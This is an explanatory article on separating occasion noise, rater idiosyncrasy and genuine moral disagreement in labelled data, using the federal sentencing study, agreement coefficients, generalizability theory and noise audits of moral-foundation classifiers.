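# Separating occasion noise, rater idiosyncrasy and genuine disagreement in moral labels

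## What can make two moral labels differ?

A moral label records someone's judgment that an act is right or wrong, or of how wrong it is. Psychologists collect such labels to study moral thinking, and AI developers collect them to train and test models. People who label the same act often disagree, and they can do so for different reasons. Someone might have answered differently on another day. Someone may have a lasting quirk, such as a habit of picking high numbers. Or people may hold different moral views. Researchers can partly separate these causes by having the same people judge the same acts more than once and working out how much of the variation in the labels comes from each.

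Suppose a woman is dying in hospital, and her elder son died in a car crash yesterday. She asks her younger son where his brother is, and he says his brother is on his way. Anna and Ben each rate how wrong this lie was, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). Anna answers 6 and Ben 3.

Anna may be more severe than Ben in general, in which case she would also rate shoplifting, broken promises and most other things about three points higher than he does. Or the two may be equally severe on average but differ over this sort of case, with Anna hard on lies, even kind ones, and Ben hard on something else. Or the difference may be temporary. Perhaps Anna found out this morning that her brother had lied to her, and next month she would answer 3 as well. These causes can also combine. For example, two of the three points could come from Anna's general severity and one from her bad morning.

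The numbers 6 and 3 fit all of these explanations. To choose between them, we need Anna's and Ben's answers about other acts, and their answers about this act on other days. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in an interview with The Conversation that nobody can spot this kind of variation in a particular judgment, only in a set of them.

An item is a case, act or text to be judged, such as the lie at the bedside. Anna and Ben are raters, though a rater can also be an AI model. An occasion is one sitting at which a rater judges an item, and a label is the single judgment recorded on that occasion, either a number on a scale or a yes-or-no verdict.

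### Spread, bias and noise

Dividing disagreement into parts requires a measure of it, usually the variance. Suppose five raters label the bedside lie 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 4, and the labels differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points. The variance is the average of the squared differences (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4), which is 2. Its square root, about 1.4, is the standard deviation, which is in points on the scale and shows roughly how far a label typically falls from the mean. The variance is harder to interpret because it is in squared points, but it can be split into parts that add up to the whole. The part that comes from one source, such as the items or the raters, is called a variance component.

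In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) set out the best-known way of splitting up disagreement between judges. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently. At least one of them must be wrong, and the patient would rather they agreed. But variability can also be welcome, and Kahneman said in a Science Friday radio interview, *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), that he wants it among his film critics.

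Their starting point is an equation about error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average error, not prejudice, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Sibony's example is a group of people forecasting how long it will take to redo a kitchen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job takes eight weeks and three people forecast four, six and eight. Their errors are −4, −2 and 0 weeks, so the bias is −2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance of the forecasts around their own mean of six, which is the square of the noise, is 8/3, or about 2.7. The squared bias and this variance add up to the mean squared error, which is 20/3, or about 6.7.

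The sum works because each error is the bias that everyone shares plus a remainder peculiar to the forecaster (here −2, 0 and 2). Squaring an error gives the bias squared, the remainder squared, and twice the product of the two. That product averages to zero because the bias is constant and the remainders average to zero. The unsquared amounts don't add up in the same way. The bias is 2 weeks and the noise about 1.6, which makes 3.6, but the square root of the mean squared error is only 2.6. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to a right-angled triangle, where the squares on the two short sides add up to the square on the long side.

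Anyone can calculate the variance in a set of labels for the bedside lie, but nobody can calculate the bias without first settling how wrong the lie was. Calculating the bias of the kitchen forecasts also required an outside fact, that the job lasted eight weeks. Without that fact, the forecasts 4, 6 and 8 are exactly as spread out as before. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to seeing a shooting target from behind, where the holes show how scattered the shots are but not where the bull's-eye is. They also state that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because the idea of an error depends on there being a true value. A judgment of how wrong a lie is surely counts as evaluative.

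An analysis that measures only the spread of labels, without reference to a correct answer, can't detect a mistake that all the raters share. If every rater in a group thinks a cruel custom is harmless, for example, their labels will have almost no variance.

### Sixteen cases and 208 judges

The noise term in the equation can be divided further when the same raters judge several items. Kahneman and colleagues show how, using *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a study of American federal judges. In the autumn of 1979, professional interviewers spent about ninety minutes with each of 264 active district judges, 208 of whom are included in the sentencing analysis. The interviewers gave every judge the same sixteen short descriptions of a convicted offender. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every rater judges every item. The crime was bank robbery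 or fraud. The descriptions also varied the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether he had pleaded guilty, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. The judges could combine prison, supervision and fines as they liked, but the figures that follow concern only prison time.

The result is a table with 208 rows, one per judge, and sixteen columns, one per case, for a total of 3,328 sentences. The mean sentence was 7.0 years. The mean for each case ranged from one year for the mildest to 15.3 years for the gravest, and judges ought to distinguish between cases in this way. The problem is the variation within a column, where 208 judges sentenced the same man for the same crime. Kahneman and colleagues call this system noise and put its standard deviation at 3.4 years. If the sentences follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random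 would differ by 3.8 years on average over the same case.

Part of the variation, called level noise, comes from differences in how severe judges generally are. Some judges gave longer sentences than others across all sixteen cases, and the judges' average sentences had a standard deviation of 2.4 years.

The rest shows up when one tries to predict a single sentence. The mean for Case C was 3.7 years. Judge 3 averaged 5.0 years over all cases, which is 2.0 years below the overall mean, so if severity were the only difference between judges, Judge 3 would have given 1.7 years in Case C. Judge 3 gave 4. This lenient judge was 2.3 years harsher on that defendant than severity alone predicts. Nearly every cell in the table has a leftover of this sort, and the standard deviation of the leftovers, again about 2.4 years, is pattern noise. The components combine as bias and noise did:

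system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The squares add for the same reason as before. A judge's severity is constant along the row and the leftovers in each row add up to zero, so the products of the two also sum to zero. With the rounded figures, 2.4² + 2.4² is 11.5, whose square root is 3.4. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 4.8 years, which is far too high.

These figures are less certain than they look, though. Clancy and colleagues attributed 45% of the variance in prison terms to the case, 21% to the judge and 34% to interactions. The interactions included both differences in how judges reacted to particular features of a case and effects of the features on one another. For example, a guilty plea went with shorter sentences for accomplices and slightly longer ones for ringleaders. Kahneman and colleagues took 11 of the 34 percentage points to be interactions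 between features and moved them to the case, which left 56% for the case, 21% for the judge and 23% for interactions. The sixteen mean sentences have a variance of 15. If 15 is 56% of the total, the total is 26.8, system noise is the remaining 11.8, and its square root is 3.4.

The original table does not seem to support that step. Dividing its sum of squared deviations for each source by the 3,328 sentences gives variances of 14.9 for the case, 7.2 for the judge and 11.4 for interactions. The 14.9 is evidently the same 15 that Kahneman and colleagues started from, but here it makes up 45% of the total. It also appears to cover all the variation among the sixteen case means, since the table's arithmetic assigns it fifteen independent comparisons, the most that sixteen means allow. If so, no feature-with-feature variation would be left to move. By this calculation, system noise was about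 4.3 years, level noise 2.7 and pattern noise 3.4, so the judges differed more over particular cases than in general severity, whereas Kahneman and colleagues calculated that the two were about equal.

The split also depends on treating severity as a fixed number of extra years. Kahneman and colleagues concede in an endnote that this is unlikely to be right and that a harsh judge probably adds a proportion. A judge who always gives 50% more than the average sentence would add half a year in the mildest case and more than seven and a half years in the gravest. The additive calculation assigns this judge 3.5 years of severity in every case and counts any departure from that figure as pattern noise, even though the judge has no special view of any case.

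### The missing second sitting

Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the study could not show how much a judge's sentences for the same case vary between occasions. Clancy and colleagues illustrated this with a small table of invented sentences. Judge Y gives five years for the same case on three different occasions, while Judge Z gives four, then six, then two. A researcher who saw only one occasion would find Z a year more lenient than Y, a year harsher, or three years more lenient, depending on the occasion.

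Variance between labels that the same rater gives to the same item at different times, without a reason for the change, is occasion noise. Kahneman and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise. The other part is the stable pattern: lasting differences between raters over particular items, once one has allowed for their severity. Squares add here too, provided that the passing part is unrelated to the lasting one:

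pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

With only one sentence per judge and case, we can estimate total pattern noise but can't separate occasion noise from the stable pattern. Kahneman and colleagues put pattern noise at 2.4 years. The 1981 data are consistent with occasion noise of 1.5 years and a stable pattern of about 1.9, but also with occasion noise of 2.0 years and a stable pattern of only 1.3.

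Kahneman and colleagues treated the whole amount as stable. They call this assumption optimistic but defend it by arguing that experienced judges have settled ideas about offences and offenders. That is plausible for judges in general, but it doesn't show how stable these judges were. Clancy and colleagues did check. Later in the interview, they asked the judges directly how much factors such as a weapon should affect a sentence, and compared the answers with how much those factors had affected the judges' sentences. Some correlations exceeded 0.9. But both sets of answers came from the same ninety-minute interview, and a mood could easily last long enough to affect both.

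A judge who was irritable throughout the interview would have lengthened all sixteen sentences, and the calculation would have counted the irritation as severity. So the level noise in a one-session study probably includes some occasion noise, although the equation above puts all of it under pattern noise.

A single sentence from a judge already includes any effect of the day it was given, so the differences between judges that Clancy and colleagues measured mix day-to-day variation with lasting differences. Their conclusion that they had probably understated the disparity in sentencing, because they had measured only differences between judges, therefore looks wrong for their sixteen cases.

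### Where moral disagreement sits

Of the three causes of differing labels, only occasion noise has its own component. If Anna would have answered 3 on another morning, for no reason she would stand by, the difference is occasion noise, and asking her again on another day can reveal it.

Unlike occasion noise, rater idiosyncrasy and genuine disagreement persist over time. Rater idiosyncrasy is a stable difference peculiar to one rater that expresses no moral view, such as a habit of using the scale or a lasting misreading of the case. Genuine disagreement is a stable difference between raters who understand the case alike but hold incompatible moral views of it. Either can produce level noise or a stable pattern. Anna's labels may all be high because she uses 6 to mean "somewhat wrong", which reflects no moral view, or because she believes people owe one another much more than Ben thinks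 they do. If only her label for this item is high, she may misread the story the same way each time, believing the younger son was after the inheritance, or she may think the dying have a right to the truth while Ben thinks mercy comes first. In all four cases, she labels the item 6 in both January and June.

The sentencing study shows signs of both causes in both level noise and pattern noise. Among the 116 judges who were asked all the relevant questions, attitudes to the aims of punishment, political ideology, region and some lesser factors together accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison terms. Judges who thought it important to keep offenders off the streets gave more prison time, and self-described liberals gave less. The 40% is probably too high, because the analysis used so many factors and so few judges, and a correlation does not prove that the views caused the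 sentences. Still, a good part of what the framework labels "level noise" seems to be moral and political opinion. Pattern noise also seems to include such opinion. The largest interaction that Clancy and colleagues found between judges and any feature of the cases involved the offence itself, and it accounted for 11.7% of the variance in prison terms. They think the judges disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with robbery.

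But some of the difference seems to come from how judges use the scale. The judges also rated the severity of various combinations of prison, supervision and fines, and they disagreed about that too. Clancy and colleagues rescored each sentence by how severe the judge who gave it considered it to be. Differences between judges in perceived severity were then associated with 39% of the variance, and features of the case with only 14%. The 39% is probably too high, because the same severity ratings were used to compute the new scores and to group the judges. Still, two judges may consider a robbery equally serious but give different sentences because three years in prison seems long to one and short to the other.

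Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this mixture, writing that a judge's lasting reaction to a case may come from a philosophy of sentencing or from a defendant who happens to look like the judge's daughter. They would expect either reaction to recur if the judge saw the case again, so no amount of repeated sentencing can show whether a principle or a chance resemblance caused it. The distinction hardly matters for their purposes, since a court should hand down the same sentence whichever judge is on duty. On Science Friday, Kahneman listed differences in values as a source of noise, the only one he listed that a more disciplined procedure would not remove. The variances cannot settle whether "noise" is the right word for a lasting difference between two people's moral views.

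Clancy and colleagues point out that identical prison sentences can also hide disagreement. Two judges might both choose three years, one because they think the crime is grave and three years is a heavy penalty, and the other because they think the crime is minor and three years is a light one. Two raters who both give the bedside lie a 4 could disagree in the same way, and their labels would add nothing to any component of noise.

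## Why can a single agreement score not tell the causes apart?

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as a single coefficient. A high coefficient suggests that the raters understood the instructions alike and will keep labelling consistently, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). A low one is harder to interpret. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on mixing language models with human raters, it may mean that the task is ambiguous, that several interpretations are valid or that the raters are inconsistent. These possibilities call for different responses, but the common coefficients don't distinguish them.

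### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest coefficient is percent agreement:

percent agreement = items on which two raters give the same label / all items

Suppose Anna and Ben judge 100 acts as wrong or not wrong. They agree that 50 of the acts are wrong and 20 are not, so their agreement is 70% (figures from Artstein and Poesio).

Some of these matches could be luck. Two raters who answered "wrong" 95% of the time without reading the cases would agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement between two such raters would be slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

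kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Anna calls 70 acts wrong and Ben 60, so by chance they would both label 42% of the acts "wrong" and 12% "not wrong", a total of 54%. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35.

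Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two observers who differ on four of ten items, an observed disagreement of 40%. Fourteen of their twenty labels are of one kind and six of the other, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time. The observed disagreement is only slightly lower than that, so alpha is only 0.095, although the observers agree on 60% of the items. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing labels, and ratings on a scale, where a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

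Kappa uses each rater's own rates to work out chance agreement, while alpha pools everyone's labels, so the two scores can differ when one rater is more severe than another. Suppose Anna calls 90 of the 100 acts wrong, including all 50 that Ben calls wrong. They agree on 60 acts, which gives a kappa of 0.20 and an alpha of about 0.05. Kappa is higher because raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance than raters who both used the pooled rate. Neither score shows whether Anna and Ben rank all 100 acts in the same order and differ only in how bad an act must be before they call it wrong, though they might.

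Something similar seems to have happened in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), where three raters decided whether online texts expressed stigma. When a new rater joined in the third round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Two raters with rates of 66.7% and 30.0% can't agree on more than 63.3% of items, however similarly they rank them. Finding this difference required each rater's rate and a comparison of each pair of raters, because the overall score would have been just as low if all three had been guessing. Even the separate rates don't show whether the newcomer would have found stigma as often on another day.

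A low score can reflect which raters did the work rather than how hard the task is. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, although the task and guidelines stayed the same. The paper attributes the spread mainly to which raters worked on which batch.

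### Item variance over total variance

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. There are several versions. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn that the choice of coefficient can move the verdict on a single dataset from "poor" to "almost perfect". The version for absolute agreement depends on whether raters give the same numbers. With the components from the sentencing study, and occasion noise separated out, it is:

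agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²)

The coefficient is item variance, which comes from some items being worse than others, divided by total variance. The total also includes variance from raters' severity, their lasting reactions to particular cases and their passing moods, and these affect the coefficient only through their sum.

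Alpha for ratings is also the share of total variance that lies between items, because it equals 1 minus the within-item variance divided by the total variance. Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha* that alpha is an intraclass correlation if the item is the only named source of variance in the model.

The ICC also depends on which items the researcher chose. If the three kinds of noise have a combined variance of 4, a variance of 12 between items gives an ICC of 0.75, and a variance of 1 gives 0.2. Adding a few murders and a few harmless jokes to a set of borderline cases would raise the ICC without making any rater more reliable.

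A second version measures consistency, and leaves out level noise:

consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²)

The consistency ICC is the right version if only the ranking of the items matters, as Mondal, Candel and colleagues explain in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (2025). If Anna always gives three points more than Ben, their consistency is perfect. In the sentencing study, where the case accounted for 45% of the variance and the judge for 21%, the agreement ICC was about 0.45 and the consistency ICC was 45/79, or about 0.57. The gap comes from differences in the judges' severity, so reporting both ICCs separates out level noise.

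If each rater labels each item only once, the other two components cannot be separated, as in the sentencing study. Mondal and colleagues therefore leave individual raters' reactions to particular items out of their model.

### Three causes with the same score

In an invented example, many raters label items on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of the items have an average label of 3 and the other half an average of 7, so the item variance is 4. Every label is 2 points above or below its item's average, so the variance within each item is also 4. The agreement ICC is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5.

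These labels could come from a group in which half the raters are harsh and always add 2 points, while the other half are lenient and always subtract 2. They could also come from raters who are equally harsh overall, but who each judge their own fixed set of items 2 points more severely than average and the rest 2 points more mildly. Or each rater might add or subtract 2 points at random on every judgment.

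| Where the 2 points come from | Agreement ICC | Consistency ICC | How often a rater repeats the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Lasting reactions to particular items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| A coin toss at each judgment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Averaging several raters' labels doesn't help tell the groups apart. With five raters, averaging divides all the noise variance by five, so the ICC of the average is 4/(4 + 0.8), or about 0.83, in every row of the table.

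A better coefficient wouldn't solve this either. If lasting reactions vary haphazardly across raters and items, the labels from one session could be identical to labels produced by coin tosses, and any formula would give the same result for both. Lasting differences can sometimes be detected in a single session. If students and pensioners react differently to the same items, for example, their labels will fall into two groups, which independent coin tosses are unlikely to produce. But one rater's idiosyncratic reactions don't produce such a pattern.

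Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Two populations of raters could each split 60% "wrong" to 40% "not wrong" on every act in a set. In the first, every rater wavers, saying "wrong" with probability 0.6 on each occasion. In the second, 60% of raters always call a given act wrong and 40% never do, and the 60% are different people for different acts. In both populations, two raters picked at random both say "wrong" 36% of the time and both say "not wrong" 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. But if we ask one rater about the same act twice, the two answers match 52% of the time in the first population and 100% in the second.

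Correcting for chance makes the score more misleading. Two labels taken from anywhere in the data also agree 52% of the time, so alpha is 0 in both populations. Krippendorff says that an alpha of 0 means reliability is absent, and that this occurs when observers can't distinguish the items or assign labels at random. That fits the waverers, but in the other population everybody has a settled verdict on every act, and "chance" describes only how one person's verdict relates to another's.

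Researchers who work with labelled text rarely report how far raters agree with themselves. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, objects that those who merge labels and those who treat disagreement as information both compare different people at one point in time. In that study, one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then did both again months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but named the functions differently. One reader of myths tells us little about moral judgment, but a comparison with other readers could not have shown that this reader was more consistent in dividing the texts than in naming the functions.

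### Random and patterned disagreement

The cause of disagreement also matters to anyone who trains a classifier on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) demonstrated this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, when many computational linguists took a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 as tolerable. They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known correct labels of five kinds, then corrupted the labels as a careless human might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000, scoring it once against the corrupted labels, which are all that a real project has, and once against the correct ones.

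When the labelling mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its score indicated. It did not learn the mistakes, even at very low values of kappa, but its score fell whenever a corrupted test label contradicted a correct prediction. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score was too high because the test labels contained the same bias. If the features were very strongly related to the correct labels, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships it happened at values that the field considered tolerable, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

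Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single agreement score can show which kind of disagreement a dataset contains, and that researchers should look for patterns. They suggest, for example, testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's on the items where the two differ. An association indicates a pattern, but there may be a pattern even if the test finds no association. The test is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two raters who disagree always give opposite answers. Comparing how often each rater says "wrong" is more informative in that case. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement coefficients, also recommends analysing patterns of disagreement.

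But we can't identify occasion noise or moral disagreement just by checking whether the disagreement is random or patterned. A rater who gets harsher towards the end of every long session produces a pattern unrelated to moral views. If hundreds of raters label a few items each and the classifier isn't given data on who labelled what, even disagreement that comes from firm convictions can look random. The simulation also started with correct labels, which nobody has for contested moral questions.

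### Removing disputed moral labels

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, went further and removed disputed labels as noise. The raters in their data had marked which moral concerns a text expresses, using categories from moral foundations theory such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. This task differs from judging an act, but raters' moral views can still affect it. One tweet celebrated the arrest of six police officers over the death of Freddie Gray, and Mokhberian and colleagues say its labels depend on whether the rater supports the police.

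They used two measures of noise. The first is the entropy of an item's labels:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the item's labels in a category, and the sum runs over all categories. Entropy is zero if every label is the same and highest if the labels are spread evenly. It is the same for the two yes-or-no populations above because it depends only on the 60/40 split.

The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to a single label. A language model represents each text as a point, with similar texts close together. Let a be the text's average distance from other texts with the same label. For every other label, one also calculates the average distance to the texts that carry it, and b is the smallest of these averages. Then:

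silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A negative silhouette means the text resembles texts with some other label more than texts with its own. Mokhberian and colleagues removed either the items with the highest entropy or the individual labels with the lowest silhouette. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict the majority label of each remaining item, and compared the results with those from removing the same share of items at random.

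Mokhberian and colleagues found that removing low-silhouette labels improved prediction on all three of their datasets (tweets, news articles and Reddit comments). Removing high-entropy items clearly helped with the tweets, but helped only slightly with Reddit and not at all with the news. They plausibly attribute the news result to how those labels were collected. Each rater searched an article for one assigned concern, so a sentence that one rater highlighted for care and another for authority looked disputed, even though neither rater could have chosen the other's category. A passage that only one rater highlighted had an entropy of zero, even if the highlight was a mistake.

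Entropy is a doubtful measure of disagreement for the tweets too, because raters could choose several categories at once. If every rater chooses both harm and cheating, they agree completely, but the entropy is the same as if half had chosen only harm and the other half only cheating.

There is still a decent case for the audit. Some labels are surely mistakes, such as the one that marked the slogan "no justice, no peace" as degradation. The random removals rule out that the model improved merely because it had less data. The model also became more confident in the majority labels after the filtering, and earlier research had linked low confidence to mislabelled items. A classifier that gives one answer per text also needs one label per text to learn from.

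None of this shows that the removed labels were errors, though. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each dataset before dividing it into training and test items, which made the test easier too. Suppose that 95% of all raters would call half of the test items wrong, and 60% would call the other half wrong. With three raters per item, the majority says "wrong" for about 99% of the first half and 65% of the second, so a classifier that always answers "wrong" is right 82% of the time. If the second half is removed, its accuracy rises to 99%, although it has learned nothing. The rise is the same whether the raters of the removed items were wavering or belonged to two firm camps. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it leaves the mix of easy and disputed items unchanged. The rise in confidence is open to the same objection, since a model's confidence will tend to be lower on disputed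 items whatever the reason for the dispute.

The silhouette measure could also discard sincere minority views. A rater with an unusual opinion of the police might label many tweets differently from everyone else, and the measure would tend to discard those labels because they were unusual. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest removing a balanced share of labels from each demographic group, or giving priority to labels from minorities. They also urge researchers to publish individual labels, not just the majority's. A test on unfiltered items would have shown whether the model had become better at predicting majority labels in general. Researchers would have had to ask the same raters again to find out whether the discarded labels were slips or settled opinions.

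## Which labelling design can separate the causes?

Whether a second round of labels can separate the causes depends on who judges which items, and when. It helps to write a label as a sum. When rater r judges item i on occasion t:

label(i, r, t) = grand mean + item(i) + rater(r) + occasion(t) + item-by-rater(i, r) + item-by-occasion(i, t) + rater-by-occasion(r, t) + remainder(i, r, t)

The grand mean is the average of all the labels, and every other term adds or subtracts some points. With invented numbers, Anna's 6 for the bedside lie could break down like this:

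| Term | What it could be in Anna's case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | The average over all acts, raters and occasions | 4.0 |
| Item | People judge this lie more mildly than most acts in the set | −1.0 |
| Rater | Anna is severe about everything | +1.0 |
| Occasion | A scandal in the news makes all raters harsher that week | +0.2 |
| Item-by-rater | Anna is always hard on kind lies | +0.8 |
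| Item-by-occasion | The scandal was about lying, so everyone is especially hard on lies that week | +0.2 |
| Rater-by-occasion | Anna slept badly and is harsh about everything that day | +0.5 |
| Remainder | Anna's brother lied to her that morning, or her finger slipped | +0.3 |

The rater term is Anna's average over all items and occasions, minus the grand mean. The item-by-rater term is her average for this lie over all occasions (4.8), minus the sum of the grand mean, the item term and the rater term (4.0). With enough labels, researchers can estimate how much each term varies, and if the terms are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the labels.

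Level noise is the variance of the rater term, and the stable pattern is the variance of the item-by-rater term. Occasion noise is the variance of the rater-by-occasion term plus that of the remainder. The occasion and item-by-occasion terms change Anna's and Ben's labels by the same amount from one week to the next, so they can't explain why two people who answer in the same week disagree. But they can make the labels differ if Anna answers during the scandal and Ben a month later, and then they count as occasion noise too.

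The remainder includes passing reactions to one act and slips. To separate them, Anna would have to judge the same act several times in one sitting, and she would probably notice the repetition.

### Generalizability theory

This approach comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced with Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser in 1963. Most researchers trace the theory to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, but the research behind that book dates mainly from the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, *Generalizability Theory References*, 2020).

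Older test theory combined all sources of error in a score into one term. But a score can vary with the form of the test, the day and the tester, as Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in their review, *Generalizability Theory*. Cronbach and colleagues gave each of these sources its own term. They argued that someone who uses a test score rarely cares about the particular day or tester, since others would have served as well. The ideal score, which they called the universe score, would be the person's average over all the observations the user would accept.

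For moral labels, the difficulty is deciding which observations to accept as interchangeable. Few researchers would mind whether Anna answered on a Tuesday or a Thursday, but whether Ben's answer can replace hers depends on the purpose. Even if the variances are the same, a court should treat lasting differences between judges as error, whereas for someone surveying moral opinion, Anna's lasting reactions are part of the result because the aim is to find out what she thinks.

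Shavelson and Webb illustrate the theory with a 1978 study of twenty disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to every survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Differences in the raters' severity had a variance of only 0.21, and their differing reactions to particular survivors had a variance of 0.27. The interaction between survivors and interviewers had a variance of 1.82, almost as large as the variance between the survivors themselves (1.84). Shavelson and Webb attribute this interaction to the interviewers obtaining different information. But the two interviews presumably took place at different times, so a survivor who was unusually anxious during one of them would have added to the same term. Because the interviewer and the time changed together, the analysis could not separate their effects.

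Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, recommended generalizability theory to researchers who annotate texts. They re-analysed a 1991 study by Shriberg and Lof in which four teams transcribed speech sounds. The level of detail accounted for 34% of the variance in agreement, the type of consonant for 26%, and the team for only 0.4%. Bayerl and Paul concluded that the transcriptions were unreliable because of the task rather than the idiosyncrasies of individuals.

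That conclusion seems too strong. The data were percentages of agreement, so a small team component shows only that no team agreed much more than the others. If the members of every team had equally strong quirks, all the teams would agree equally little, and the team component would still be small. Researchers need the individual labels to measure quirks.

Bayerl and Paul also suggest retraining raters when differences between them account for much of the variance. This is sensible when raters are labelling consonants, but when they are making moral judgements, retraining could change their opinions.

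### What each design can separate

| Design | What researchers can estimate | What they can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | Total variance | Item variance and all three kinds of noise |
| Several raters per item, identities discarded | Item variance and total noise | Level noise, stable pattern and occasion noise |
| Crossed design on one occasion | Item variance, severity on that day, and pattern noise as a whole | Lasting severity from the day's mood; stable pattern from passing reactions |
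| Crossed design, all items repeated on another day | Item variance, level noise, stable pattern and occasion noise | Rater idiosyncrasy from genuine disagreement |
| Crossed design, each rater repeats a random sample of items | The same, but less precisely | The same |
| Crowd design, few raters share items | Level noise, if raters receive items at random or enough raters overlap | Stable pattern from passing reactions; without overlap, item variance from both |

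Discarding the raters' identities loses information that takes almost no effort to keep. If Anna labels fifty items and is severe, her labels will all tend to be high. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating responses as independent across items, when in practice one person labels many of them. A pseudonym for each rater is enough to show which labels came from the same person.

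A crossed design on one occasion can separate severity from pattern noise. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters judged how well emojis chosen by language models suited 290 items. Among the sources the analysis treated as random, differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the item-by-rater interaction for 22.9%, and the items for only 7.3%. As in the sentencing study, the analysis has no term for occasion, so passing moods and reactions may have added to the first two figures.

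Repeating every item on another day solves this problem, and the raters don't all need to answer on the same days. Anna could answer in January and March, and Ben in February and April. Bayerl and Paul show that such designs reduce the seven variance components to five, which here would be item, rater, item-by-rater, occasion within rater, and remainder. Those are enough to estimate level noise, the stable pattern and occasion noise. Researchers just can't tell whether a change was peculiar to one rater or would have affected everyone that week.

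Repeating a random sample of items takes fewer judgments than repeating them all. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) used this design, though for judgments about events in pictures, not moral ones. Five months after the original task, six raters judged a random selection of their images again. Their first and second judgments had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different raters. So the raters differed from one another, but some of that difference would have appeared even between two sittings of the same person.

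Crowd designs are harder to analyse. Suppose Anna labels items 1 to 20 and Ben labels items 21 to 40, and Anna's average is higher. She may be more severe, or the acts she labelled may have been worse. If Carla labels some items from both batches, researchers can compare Anna and Ben with her. Random assignment also helps, since the batches will then be about equally grave on average. Measuring occasion noise doesn't require overlap between raters, because Anna and Ben can each repeat a few of their own items. But researchers can detect Anna's lasting reaction to one act only if other people judge that act too.

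A small study gives rough estimates even if its design is well chosen. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated variance components the theory's Achilles heel. For example, if everybody answers on the same two occasions, the estimate for the occasion term is based on a single difference between two averages.

### What counts as another occasion?

If Anna judges the bedside lie twice within an hour, her mood will probably be much the same both times. Repeats within a session can reveal slips and momentary wavering, but a bad night's sleep affects both labels, so its effect looks like severity. Repeats on different days can reveal the effect of mood as well.

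Short gaps also let raters copy their earlier labels from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose Anna would repeat 70% of her verdicts if she judged every act afresh, but she remembers and copies her first answer for 40% of the acts. Her answers will then match on those 40% and on 70% of the remaining 60%, a total of 82%. On a rating scale, memory also makes the stable pattern look larger. If Anna gave the lie an extra point because of her brother and copies that rating a week later, her passing reaction will look like a lasting one.

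Researchers can leave a longer gap, as Shvets did with the reader of Sumerian myths, whose readings were five weeks to ten months apart. But this gives the rater more time to learn or to change their mind permanently. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters labelled the same texts before and after a period of annotation work. A changed label in such a study may come from what the rater learned in between rather than from occasion noise.

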